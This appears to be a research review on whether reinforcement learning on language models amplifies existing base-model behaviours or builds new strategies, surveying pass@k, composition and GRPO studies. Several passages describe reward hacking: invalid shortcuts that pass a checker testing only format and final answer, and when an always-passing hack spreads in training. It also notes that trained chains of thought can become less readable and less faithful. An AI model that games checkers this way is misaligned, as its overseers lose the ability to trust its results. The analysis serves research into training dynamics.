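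He also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on school math problems. Its average success rate on the test problems rose from 21% to 37.5%. The rate climbed quickly to 100% on some problems, oscillated on others, and hardly moved where it started at zero. These patterns resemble the theory, but the gain was much smaller than the theory predicts. At the experiment's β of 0.1, the formula predicts a success rate close to 100% on nearly every problem the model had any chance of solving. Real training takes small, noisy steps with a network that can't adjust each problem separately, so the tilt predicts the direction of change better than its size.

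### Winners among the successes

Conditioning on success preserves the relative probabilities of successful outputs. If the base model solves a problem by one method in 2% of attempts and by another in 1%, the first should still be twice as common after training. In practice, the more common method may replace the other entirely. The model produces it more often, so the algorithm reinforces it more often, and the difference in frequency grows.

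Rad and colleagues show that under GRPO with expected gradients, the successful option with the highest initial probability eventually displaces the others. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows a similar effect in a small simulation with three equally correct tokens. Even when all three began with the same probability, chance differences in sampling gave one an early lead, and it ended up with nearly all of the probability. The overall success rate stayed high. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically for whole strategies under GRPO and two related algorithms, and finds that probability shifts faster between strategies than among the solutions within a strategy.

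So the conditioning formula may overstate the prospects of a rare behavior when a common one also succeeds. It predicts that the rare behavior will remain among the successes, but training can eliminate it. A higher reward for the rare behavior can reverse this, but only after a delay. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) simulates a case in which a rare action earns more than a common one. The common action becomes more likely at first, but with longer training the rare action can overtake it.

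Rad and colleagues study training with a checker that makes mistakes, passing some bad answers and failing some good ones. Training increases the share of good answers whenever they pass more often than bad answers do. The size of the gap affects how fast this happens but not the final result, a pattern they call "rate, not fate". In their experiments on Python tasks with a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose when good answers passed more often and fell when bad answers did, as the theory predicts.

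The same equation applies to a hack that always passes, competing with honest attempts that pass half the time. If nothing else changed, the hack would eventually dominate, however rare it was at first. But the spread of rewards is now large, so dividing by it gives rare successes no special boost, and the time goes back up to about 10,000 units for a hack with a base rate of 1 in 10,000. Long before that, training would have made successful honest programs more common and failing ones less common. As the honest pass rate approaches 100%, the hack loses its advantage and stops growing. A rare hack can therefore become common only if it spreads before the model learns to do the task properly, which happens quickly on easy tasks.

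### Why zero stays zero

Both growth equations give dp/dt = 0 when p = 0, since a behavior that never appears never earns a reward. Rad and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can reweight the reasoning a model already has but can't reliably extend it. Davis and Recht similarly say that when training uses only correct answers, refining the algorithm won't help if neither the base model nor the engineer can supply a correct answer.

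Wu and colleagues state this as a theorem. If the base model gives an output zero probability, training never samples it, so it never contributes to an update. They conclude that its probability stays zero after every step.

But a language model almost never gives an output a probability of exactly zero, because the function that turns its scores into probabilities always returns positive numbers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and offer a second theorem about outputs too improbable to appear in any realistic sample. It shows that pushing the model away from wrong answers can multiply the probability of such an output by at most exp(2ηTK), where η is the learning rate, T the length of the output in tokens and K the number of updates. They treat this factor as negligible because any fixed multiple of a sufficiently small number is still small. But with a learning rate of 0.001, 1,000 tokens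 and 1,000 updates, the factor is e²⁰⁰⁰, so the bound excludes almost nothing for a real output with a fixed starting probability.

Both theorems also leave out what the model learns from its other successes. They assume that an output's probability changes only when training samples that output or pushes probability away from a wrong answer. In a neural network, however, all outputs depend on the same weights. A model rewarded for checking short calculations may become more likely to check long ones, even if no sampled attempt at a long one included a check. Its rate of checking long calculations would then rise from almost zero to a level that reward can increase further, and the growth equations would apply from there. Partial credit could also help by rewarding attempts that come closer to the behavior before any attempt shows it. The strongest form of the amplification view therefore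 holds for a model that stores each output's probability separately. How far it holds for a real network depends on how much learning carries over from one output to another.

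## The creation view: training builds strategies the base model lacked

According to the creation view, reward first strengthens skills the model can already use on easy problems, and the model then combines those skills to solve hard problems by methods that almost never appeared in the base model's samples. To test this, researchers need to know what the pretraining data contained, which is hard to establish for a model trained on much of the internet.

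### An artificial language with known pretraining data

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this difficulty by inventing a language. It has 20 letters, each with one to three rules for replacing it with a longer string. For example, a can become qs, q can become nd, and s can become iq. Applying a rule is called an expansion, and reversing one is called a contraction. The researchers trained a small network only on random chains of 5 to 50 of these steps. The chains had no goal, and each line contained only one expansion or contraction.

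During reinforcement learning, the model receives an expanded word and a target letter, and has to contract the word to that letter. Getting from ndiq to a takes three contractions: ndiq → qiq → qs → a. The model may write at most 256 tokens, which is enough to write out one contraction at a time only at the easiest of the five difficulty levels. At the other four, it has to combine steps that depend on each other (a macro contraction, such as nds → a) or steps that are independent (a parallel contraction, such as ndiq → qs). The reward is 1 if the steps are properly formatted and end at the target letter, and 0 otherwise.

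On the two hardest levels, the base model solved no problems even with 1,024 attempts per problem. After training with GRPO, the model solved problems at both levels within 16 attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that the base model did not contain these solutions in any practical sense, and that reinforcement learning built them from single contractions and short runs of contractions.

### Single steps first, combined steps later

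Because the researchers knew every rule of the language, they could check each line the model wrote and follow how the new solutions developed. At first, the model mainly got better at single contractions. Later it began to produce valid macro and parallel contractions and reused them until they formed a stable repertoire. Abdulsalam and colleagues call this process chunking, a term from research on how people acquire skills such as chess.

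They compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which samples attempts at the same prompts, discards the failures and trains the model to imitate the successes. Rejection fine-tuning improved the model early on but then stalled. It also produced many invalid shortcuts (contractions that no rule allows). These were a small reward hack: they could still earn the reward because the checker tested only the format and the final letter.

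GRPO also learns from the failures. Suppose that n of the G attempts in a group succeed, and that some feature appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Abdulsalam and colleagues show that the net push on that feature is roughly proportional to

√(n(G − n)) · (k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)).

The feature becomes more common only if it is more frequent among successes than among failures. For example, suppose two attempts in a group of four succeed. A valid macro appears in both successes and neither failure, while an invalid shortcut appears in one success and both failures. The formula gives +2 for the macro and −1 for the shortcut. Rejection fine-tuning would train on both successes, including the one with the shortcut. With unlimited samples and very small updates, the two methods would push the model in the same direction, which may be why rejection fine-tuning did well at first.

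This comparison suppresses invalid steps only if they tend to occur in failed attempts. A single invalid line from the starting word straight to the target would always have earned the reward, and GRPO would have reinforced it if the model had produced it. So the tendency toward valid solutions presumably also depended on what the pretrained model was likely to produce.

The researchers therefore varied the pretraining data by giving contractions extra weight, which made them more likely. When three expansions and one contraction are possible, a weight of 1 gives the contraction a 25% chance and a weight of 4 gives it 57%. A higher weight also produces longer runs of contractions. Models pretrained with a low weight never reliably learned to combine steps. To test whether the number of contractions or their arrangement mattered, the researchers created another dataset with about as many contractions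 as at weight 2, but in shorter runs. A model pretrained on this dataset behaved much like one pretrained at weight 1.

This fits poorly with a simple version of the amplification view, in which the frequency of single contractions would predict what training can achieve. But a run of contractions is also a behavior with a base rate, and counting those runs might have given a better forecast.

### A language model that learns to skip steps

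Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model about a hundred times larger. The task was to simplify Boolean circuits, which are sequences of logical operations such as AND and OR. They replaced the operations' names with arbitrary tokens and taught the model what the tokens meant by fine-tuning it on examples that removed one operation at a time. They then trained it with GRPO, rewarding correct final answers of at most 128 tokens, too few to solve the harder circuits one operation at a time.

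After fine-tuning alone, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits at the easiest level, but rarely solved a harder one even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of the four harder levels within 16 attempts. Each of these solutions contained at least one valid macro, and an exact check found no invalid steps.

The macros generalized beyond memorized strings. The trained model simplified X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) to X in one step on all 20 circuits where this applied, with different variable names each time. This works because exclusive-or (⊕) is true only when its two inputs differ, so Y ⊕ Y is always false. The model also simplified X OR (Y ⊕ Y) to X on 7 of 9 circuits, although no example had shown this step and reinforcement learning had never required it. But in 11 opportunities it never simplified (X AND Y) OR X to X, which works differently because no part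 of the expression has a constant value.

The replication has less of the control that made the first experiment informative. Qwen3-4B's pretraining text very probably includes algebra in which the writer skips steps. The arbitrary names hide what the operations mean, but they don't remove a general habit of doing two steps at once. Abdulsalam and colleagues make a similar objection to an earlier experiment on composition, which also started from a large pretrained model.

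### From f and g to f(g(x))

In that experiment, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, 2025) taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to apply 25 functions that transform a string, for example by removing its vowels or sorting its characters. Each function had a meaningless name, such as func_16. The model first produced solutions with the definitions in the prompt. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the correct solutions without the definitions, so it had to remember what each function did.

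Next, they trained the model on problems that applied one function to the output of another, and rewarded it for correct answers. They tested it on combinations of functions that it had learned in the first stage but had not seen during reinforcement learning.

| Training after the model had learned the functions | Accuracy with two functions | Accuracy with three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
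| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

On problems with five functions, the model trained on a mixture of single functions and pairs beat the starting model by 4 percentage points at one attempt and by about 25 points at 1,024 attempts. If training had only made existing solutions more common, the starting model should have caught up as the number of attempts grew. The gap did narrow on single functions and pairs. Yuan and colleagues argue that standard benchmarks can hide new skills because they include many problems the base model can already solve.

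The skill also transferred to Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Models that had learned the basics of Countdown by fine-tuning solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. Those also trained with reinforcement learning on the string problems solved 35%. A model that had the same string training but hadn't learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

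However, the starting model probably had some ability to combine functions. Yuan and colleagues used another language model to classify the answers to three-function problems. Before reinforcement learning, more than half of the failures ignored the combination of functions, and more than 35% misunderstood its structure. After training on two-function problems, no answer ignored the combination, and most failures came from mistakes in applying individual functions. An advocate of amplification could say that the starting model occasionally worked through the functions in the right order, and that reward made this much more common. The training procedure also discarded every group in which all 16 attempts failed, so the model learned only from two-function problems it could sometimes solve. Amplification is a less complete explanation for the results on problems with three or more functions,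 because training never rewarded a solution of that length.

Other experiments show that knowing the parts is often not enough. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model learned to solve individual algebra problems and then trained on chains of three to five of them. Reinforcement learning helped substantially if earlier fine-tuning had included two-part chains, but not at all if it had included only single problems. According to the paper, this result is in tension with the findings of Yuan and colleagues. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues rewarded pairs, which a model is more likely to solve by chance than longer chains.

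*OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills produced strong gains on each skill, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that required both. Yuan and colleagues think this may be because the training never rewarded combining the skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) recommends training on combined tasks, because what the model learns from them transfers back to the individual skills.

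Some evidence for composition comes from less artificial settings. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins existing problems so that the model needs the answer to one to solve the next. A model with 4 billion parameters reached 69% accuracy on chains of three problems after training on chains of two, compared with 40% after training on the original problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78% and 58%.

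But a model may learn some ways of combining skills much sooner than others. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represents solutions to Countdown puzzles as trees, in which each branch is a smaller calculation. The models mastered shallow trees that divided the work evenly before deep, lopsided ones. Even among trees of the same depth, they still had trouble with those that put most of the work on the right-hand branch. This suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't teach one general ability to combine skills.

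### Longer training and training with answers

If combined steps appear only after the model has improved at single steps, a short training run may end before they form. *ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues, claims that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve. In experiments by Yue and colleagues, however, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% as training continued, but pass@256 fell. Making 32 attempts per prompt during training instead of 8 helped slightly, but the base model still did better when both models had enough attempts at test time. Yue and colleagues left open whether a much larger run could overcome this.

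Both outcomes are possible if long training expands a model's abilities only on suitable problems. In the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, further training on single functions did little to improve performance on combinations, however many attempts the model was given, while training that included pairs of functions improved it much more. So the number of training steps alone does little to predict whether a model will acquire a new strategy.

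Marks and colleagues cite two studies on opposite sides of this question, one by Guo and colleagues on ciphers and one by Donoway and colleagues on chess puzzles. Both provide only indirect evidence, because they trained models on examples with answers, whereas outcome reward requires a model to find the answers itself. The chess results suggest that later training can add something that pretraining did not. The cipher results are more discouraging for the creation view, since an unfamiliar cipher would probably be even harder to learn if the model first had to produce correct answers by chance.

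### How an advocate of amplification can reply

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities depends on what the base model can already do, and proposes two measurements. Full-solution support is the base model's pass@K on a problem, where K is the largest affordable number of attempts. Primitive coverage measures whether the model can carry out each step of a solution when told which step to perform. If the success rates on the separate steps are q₁, …, q_m, then

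primitive coverage = min(q₁, …, q_m).

It uses the lowest rate because one unreliable step can spoil the whole solution.

When both measurements are high, Qu expects reinforcement learning to amplify solutions the model already has. When the model can perform the steps but rarely combines them into a full solution, reinforcement learning can help if full solutions appear often enough to earn rewards. If the model can neither perform the steps nor produce full solutions, it probably needs other training first. These categories have no fixed boundaries, since a solution too rare for a short training run may be common enough for a long one.

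Qu tested these ideas with two operations on a string of five digits. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, going back to zero after nine. Each problem required a sequence of two to four operations that included both kinds. The reward required every intermediate result and the final answer to be correct. Three small models learned to perform each operation separately with almost perfect accuracy. Some versions then received 100 or 300 examples of combined operations, and all received the same reinforcement learning.

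| Model | Combined examples | pass@64 before reinforcement learning | pass@1 before | pass@1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 18.0% | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 89.3% | 75.1% | 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 7.3% | 4.6% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 300 | 53.3% | 19.2% | 86.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 47.6% |
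| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 63.3% | 54.8% | 97.9% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 300 | 98.7% | 96.0% | 98.9% |

Without combined examples, the two Qwen models learned nothing from reinforcement learning, even though they had mastered both operations. Gemma did learn, apparently because training amplified rare successes it already had. Qu found in the training logs that, before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of these only once, its success rate was about 1 in 21,000. The test on separate problems had missed these successes.

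The same caution applies to the artificial-language experiment. If a model fails 1,024 times on a problem, a researcher can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 0.3%. A complete solution can also be far rarer than its parts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model gets each required macro right in 1% of attempts, and that the hardest problems need four independent macros. It would solve such a problem once in 100 million attempts on average, so 1,024 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If reinforcement learning on one-macro problems raised the success rate for each macro to 80%, the model would solve the four-macro problems in about 41% of attempts. Each macro would be 80 times as likely as before, and the complete solution about 41 million times as likely.

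An advocate of amplification can therefore accept that the base model almost never produced the complete solutions and still hold that training only made their parts more common. Whether a new combination of old parts counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition. But the artificial-language experiment complicates this reply, because macros became common after the model had improved at single contractions. Early training may have made macros easier to discover, in which case their rate in the base model would understate how easily later training could reinforce them.

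Qu's measure of the parts is also not fully reliable. Some models learned the first operation separately but saw the second only in 300 examples that combined the two. They failed almost every separate test of the second operation, yet reinforcement learning raised their success on combined problems from below 1% to between 17% and 40%. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not show that measuring the parts improves a forecast based on full-solution support alone.

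### Reasoning that people find hard to read

*How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, a short essay, gives another argument for creation: strong reinforcement learning can make the reasoning a model writes before its answer less readable and a less faithful account of how it reached that answer. If training only chose among humanlike characters, the essay argues, this reasoning should remain broadly humanlike. The essay includes no measurements of when the reasoning changes or by how much.

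How much this counts against the selection view depends on how the network uses the reasoning. Marks and colleagues say their model predicts readable reasoning if the network treats it as the Assistant's own thoughts. If the network instead uses it as a calculation that helps produce the Assistant's behavior, their model may make no prediction about its readability.

Unreadable reasoning fits more easily with amplification. A base model sometimes writes abbreviated or odd text, and training with a length limit could reward that style. In the circuit experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues, for example, the model had to skip steps to stay within 128 tokens, though the steps it wrote remained valid and checkable. Odd wording could also spread even if it doesn't help, because GRPO gives every token in a successful attempt the same credit.

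The evidence against amplification would be stronger if the trained model had developed a way of using text that the base model could not follow. A method Qu proposes for studying composition could help test this. It gives the base model the first t steps of a correct solution, measures its success rate, H(t), and compares it with the rate without help, H(0). Researchers could do the same with unreadable reasoning from the trained model, cut off before the answer appears. If the text helped the base model about as much as it helped the trained one, the base model could still use its meaning. If it helped only the trained model, reinforcement learning would probably have created a new way of using text.

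## What repeated sampling of base models shows

Much of the disagreement between the amplification and creation views is about what a base model can do given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues measured this by sampling up to 1,024 answers per problem from models before and after reinforcement learning and comparing their pass@k. If training creates new abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the earlier model misses even in many attempts.

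### The trained model wins early and loses late

Most of the mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Other researchers had trained these models with GRPO directly after pretraining. The six benchmarks ranged from grade-school word problems to AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school competition.

At k = 1, the trained models did better. As k grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Even a trained model that started nearly 30 points ahead on AIME 2024 eventually fell behind. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in mathematics problems with images, although the starting models in those tests had already been trained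 to follow instructions.

For example, suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each in 2% of attempts. After training, the model solves one in 90% of attempts and never solves the other.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45% |
| 10 | 18% | 50% |
| 35 | 51% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

On a single problem, a higher success rate per attempt means a higher pass@k for every k. The curves can therefore cross only if training made the model worse at some problems and better at others. They can cross even if the trained model still occasionally solves the problems it got worse at. For example, if it solved the second problem in 0.1% of attempts, its average pass@256 over both problems would be about 61%, well below the base model's.

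The results for individual problems fit this explanation. On Minerva, training increased the number of problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved nearly every time and reduced the number it solved in 10% or 20% of attempts. But it also increased the number the model never solved.

The drop in pass@256 came mostly late in training. In a separate run on 2,000 competition problems, pass@1 on held-out problems rose from 10.2% to 25.1% in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 fell only from 69.1% to 68.3%. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose another 3 points and pass@256 fell by more than 4 points.

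### Were the trained model's solutions already there?

A crossover shows that training lost some solutions, but not where the trained model's own solutions came from, so Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and the model trained from it solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, all but one of which the starting model had also solved.

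They then asked how likely the base model was to write the trained model's answers. For an answer of T tokens, they computed its perplexity,

PPL = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)),

which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step. They drew 16 answers from each model to two AIME problems. The base model gave the trained model's answers perplexities in the lower part of the range for its own answers, so they looked like answers it was especially likely to write.

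Two problems are a small sample, and an average over tokens can hide a rare step. One token with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token answer by only about 1.4%, but the base model would almost never write that answer. Low perplexity suggests that the trained model has not developed a new way of writing, but it can't rule out a decisive step that the base model hardly ever takes.

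In distillation, a model learns by imitating the written solutions of a stronger model. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed above its base model across the whole pass@k curve. This shows that pass@k can detect an expansion in the set of problems a model can solve, and that a model of this size could learn more. Unlike outcome reward, however, distillation gives the model correct solutions.

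As in Mroueh's experiment, the gains were in the direction the amplification view predicts but much smaller than it predicts. If training amounted to conditioning on success, the trained model's pass@1 would at least match the base model's pass@256. But in the longer run described above, pass@1 on the training problems reached only 42.5%, while the base model's pass@256 was 67.2%. On held-out problems, the gap was more than 40 points for six different algorithms.

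### Counting gains and losses

Wu and colleagues used more attempts, up to 8,192 per problem in mathematics and 16,384 on some puzzles. They counted a solution as within a model's reach if the model found it in that many attempts. Among the models they tested was a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the *ProRL* project on prolonged training. Of 3,404 problems, the models from before and after training both solved 2,388 and both failed on 793. Only the trained model solved another 48, and only the earlier model solved the remaining 175.

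All eight trained models in the comparison lost more problems than they gained, though the margins varied greatly.

| Trained model | Problems gained | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, second version | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 28 | 56 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 16 | 23 |

Some of these changes are luck. If a model solves a problem once in 8,192 attempts on average, it has about a 63% chance of solving it at least once in any batch of that size, so two batches from the same model would give different results nearly half the time. But luck should produce about as many gains as losses, so it could easily explain 16 against 23 but not 48 against 175.

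The gains were mostly in puzzles, such as coloring graphs or transforming rows of symbols. Wu and colleagues offer two explanations. In some puzzles, the starting model could already produce parts of a solution but rarely put them together. In others, it had some ability to solve the puzzle but didn't write the answer in the format the checker required. Only the first kind of gain gives the creation view any support.

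Most of these starting models were not base models. The *ProRL* model, for example, started from one that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Wu and colleagues also trained a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on one set of problems, either by imitation or by reinforcement learning. With 256 attempts per problem on Minerva, imitation gained 28 problems and lost 18, while reinforcement learning gained 12 and lost 34. On AIME 2025, however, reinforcement learning gained two problems and lost none.

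### Right answers from wrong reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have about a 64% chance of including the correct answer. A model can do better by guessing plausible numbers, so a high pass@1024 may be weak evidence that it can solve the problem.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that guessing explains much of the crossover in mathematics. It proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if the answer is correct and so is the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning the model writes before its answer. An AI judge checked each chain of thought several times, and the researchers inspected doubtful cases by hand.

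Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by the *DAPO* method, which Yue and colleagues had also tested. On ordinary pass@k, the base model again caught up. On the stricter measure, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The lead was smaller on two easier benchmarks, and training brought no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that Minerva was too different from the training data, which contained only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

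Yue and colleagues read some of the models' reasoning to check whether correct answers came from guessing. Among the hardest grade-school problems that each model solved, the base model had at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. So guessing affected both models, but it didn't account for most of the base model's successes. These were 7-billion-parameter models and the AIME sample was tiny, so the result doesn't settle what a larger base model does.

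The AI judge may also introduce a bias. Yue and colleagues left out a seventh AIME problem because the base model had skipped steps and they couldn't tell whether its reasoning was correct. If base models skip steps more often than trained ones, a strict judge would underestimate the base models. Even an accurate judge would show only that the base model rarely reasons correctly in up to 1,024 attempts, which anyone who thinks reinforcement learning amplifies rare behaviors already expects.

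Programming gives cleaner evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass a good set of tests by luck. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B had higher pass@k than its starting model on most versions of LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems. Skywork-OR1 also stayed ahead of its starting model on the version they tested, though at large k the two differed only on the medium and hard problems. Yet Wu and colleagues counted more losses than gains for both trained models over a wider range of tasks. These findings are compatible if training expanded coverage in competitive programming and reduced it elsewhere.

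### Coverage can rise on one task and fall on another

The latest results make it harder to defend any general rule about coverage. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO for 200 steps on 48,000 math problems. They drew 1,024 answers to each test problem both before and after training.

| Benchmark | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@1024 before | pass@1024 after |
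|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple-choice science) | 36.7% | 46.0% | 100% | 97.5% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7% | 25.8% | 63.1% | 63.7% |
| BoxNet (planning puzzles) | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

Lower coverage was the most common result in mathematics, though not on AIME 2025. Each AIME change in the table is two problems out of 30. Gemma 3, an instruction-tuned model that received the same training, lost coverage on both AIME sets.

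The result on BoxNet, a puzzle neither model had trained on, is much larger. Gemma's pass@1024 rose from 16% to 30% even though its pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3%, the reverse of the usual crossover. When the researchers added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training, its pass@1024 on BoxNet reached 67%.

Wu and colleagues attributed gains on some puzzles, including BoxNet, partly to learning the required answer format. That could be true here too, but the evidence is mixed. Qwen's score on a separate test of following instructions fell from 66.2% to 59.6% after the mathematics training, so the gain probably doesn't come from following instructions better in general.

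Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that coverage can rise or fall without the model learning any new strategy. In their model, a network first chooses a strategy and then carries it out, and training on one problem changes how likely it is to choose each strategy on similar problems. Suppose training makes a useful strategy more common and so raises the success rate on an unseen puzzle from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500. Pass@1 would still be almost zero, but pass@1024 would rise from about 10% to 87%. If training instead made the necessary strategy rarer and lowered the success rate from 1 in 500 to 1 in 10,000, pass@1024 would fall by the same amount. Coverage at a given k therefore depends mainly on problems with success rates around 1/k, which have almost no effect on pass@1.

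The mathematical model shows that a rise in pass@1024 does not prove that reinforcement learning created new strategies. The model also cannot establish that amplification caused the BoxNet gain, because it assumes from the start that the set of strategies is fixed.

The researchers also used a language model to classify the strategies in 16 answers from each version of Qwen to each of 240 questions. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming problem, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used binary search, which is faster. Sixteen samples can't establish that binary search was new, because a strategy that the base model used 10% of the time would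 be missing from a sample of that size about once in five.

### The starting point and the number of attempts

Reinforcement learning may affect a base model differently from a model that has already learned from example solutions. For *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model and saved copies along the way. They trained some copies directly with reinforcement learning and others first by imitating example solutions and then with reinforcement learning.

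On grade-school mathematics, reinforcement learning without prior imitation training improved both pass@1 and pass@32. It raised pass@1 from about 2% to about 18% even on a copy of the model trained on only 4 billion tokens, although some runs on early copies failed to improve. When imitation training came first, it raised pass@32 substantially, and the reinforcement learning that followed lowered it slightly. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the narrowing reported elsewhere comes from the imitation stage. They suggest that this stage has already trained the model on solutions to the same questions, so reinforcement learning is left to refine those solutions.

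The order of training could explain some of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. Yue and colleagues studied mathematics models that had no imitation stage, and these still lost coverage at large k. Bansal and colleagues also stopped at k = 32, which may be too early to see a crossover. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, the trained version of Qwen was still ahead on AIME 2024 at k = 256, by 78.9% to 75.9%, and fell behind only at k = 1,024, so stopping at k = 32 would have made it look as if training had expanded coverage.

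Bansal and colleagues also gave the copies eight worked examples in the prompt before reinforcement learning, because they couldn't reliably follow the question format, and none afterward. Despite this difference, the base results were useful for forecasting, since copies with higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had higher pass@k after it.

Most of this evidence comes from problems that a model solves in a single response. Yue and colleagues suggested that repeated interaction with an environment might let a model find solutions it would not otherwise produce. In *KARL* (2026), Databricks' AI research group trained GLM 4.5 Air, an already post-trained model, to answer questions by searching large document collections. The model writes a query, reads the results and decides what to search for next. It summarizes the history when it gets too long, and the reward for the final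 answer trains both the searches and the summaries.

Training on two kinds of search task also improved results on four others. The trained model did better still with several parallel attempts, matching Claude Opus 4.6 with ten, so its attempts did not all take the same approach. The researchers regard the gains as more than sharpening. But training could have improved results on new tasks either by making existing general search habits more common or by building new ones. Distinguishing these would require knowing how often the starting model already searched in the successful way.

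### What a failure to find a solution means

If a model fails n times in a row, the highest success rate p plausible at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For large n, p is approximately 3/n.

| Attempts, all failures | The success rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% |
| 8,192 | 0.037% |

The same limit applies to anyone who samples a base model to look for reward hacks. Because reinforcement learning draws many more answers, it can find behaviors that such a test misses. The experiment by Cheng and colleagues drew about 1.6 million answers over 200 training steps. A behavior that appeared in 1 in 10,000 answers across all problems would turn up about 160 times in that many answers. Someone who drew 1,024 answers to a single problem would have about a 90% chance of never seeing it.

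Training may also sample a wider range of outputs than testing does. Yue and colleagues trained their own models at temperature 1 but tested them at 0.6. Testing at a high temperature wouldn't simply fix this, because their base model became incoherent above 1. They also tried raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. This improved its coverage slightly, but it still fell short of the base model's coverage, so reduced randomness explains only part of the loss.

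The opposite error, crediting a model with an ability it doesn't have, becomes more likely as k grows. GPQA-Diamond questions have four options, so 16 random guesses would include the right answer about 99% of the time. So the base model's perfect score at 1,024 attempts is no evidence that it can answer every question, and the trained model's 97.5% is weak evidence that it lost any ability.

A base model can also recall an answer from its pretraining data. Wen and colleagues raise this possibility for MATH-500 and AMC23, another competition set. They note that the trained model's advantage was clearest on AIME 2025, which appeared after Qwen2.5's training data ended. Pass@k counts a memorized solution that appears once in several hundred attempts the same as one the model worked out, but a memorized solution does not show that the model has a rare but general method that reinforcement learning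 could amplify.

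## Whether pretraining decides which behavior wins

If outcome reward amplifies what a base model already does, changing the pretraining data should change which behavior becomes dominant. Repeated sampling from a fixed base model can't test this, so some researchers have pretrained their own models, or altered existing ones before reinforcement learning, and compared how the same reward affected each.

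### Models trained from scratch on known mixtures

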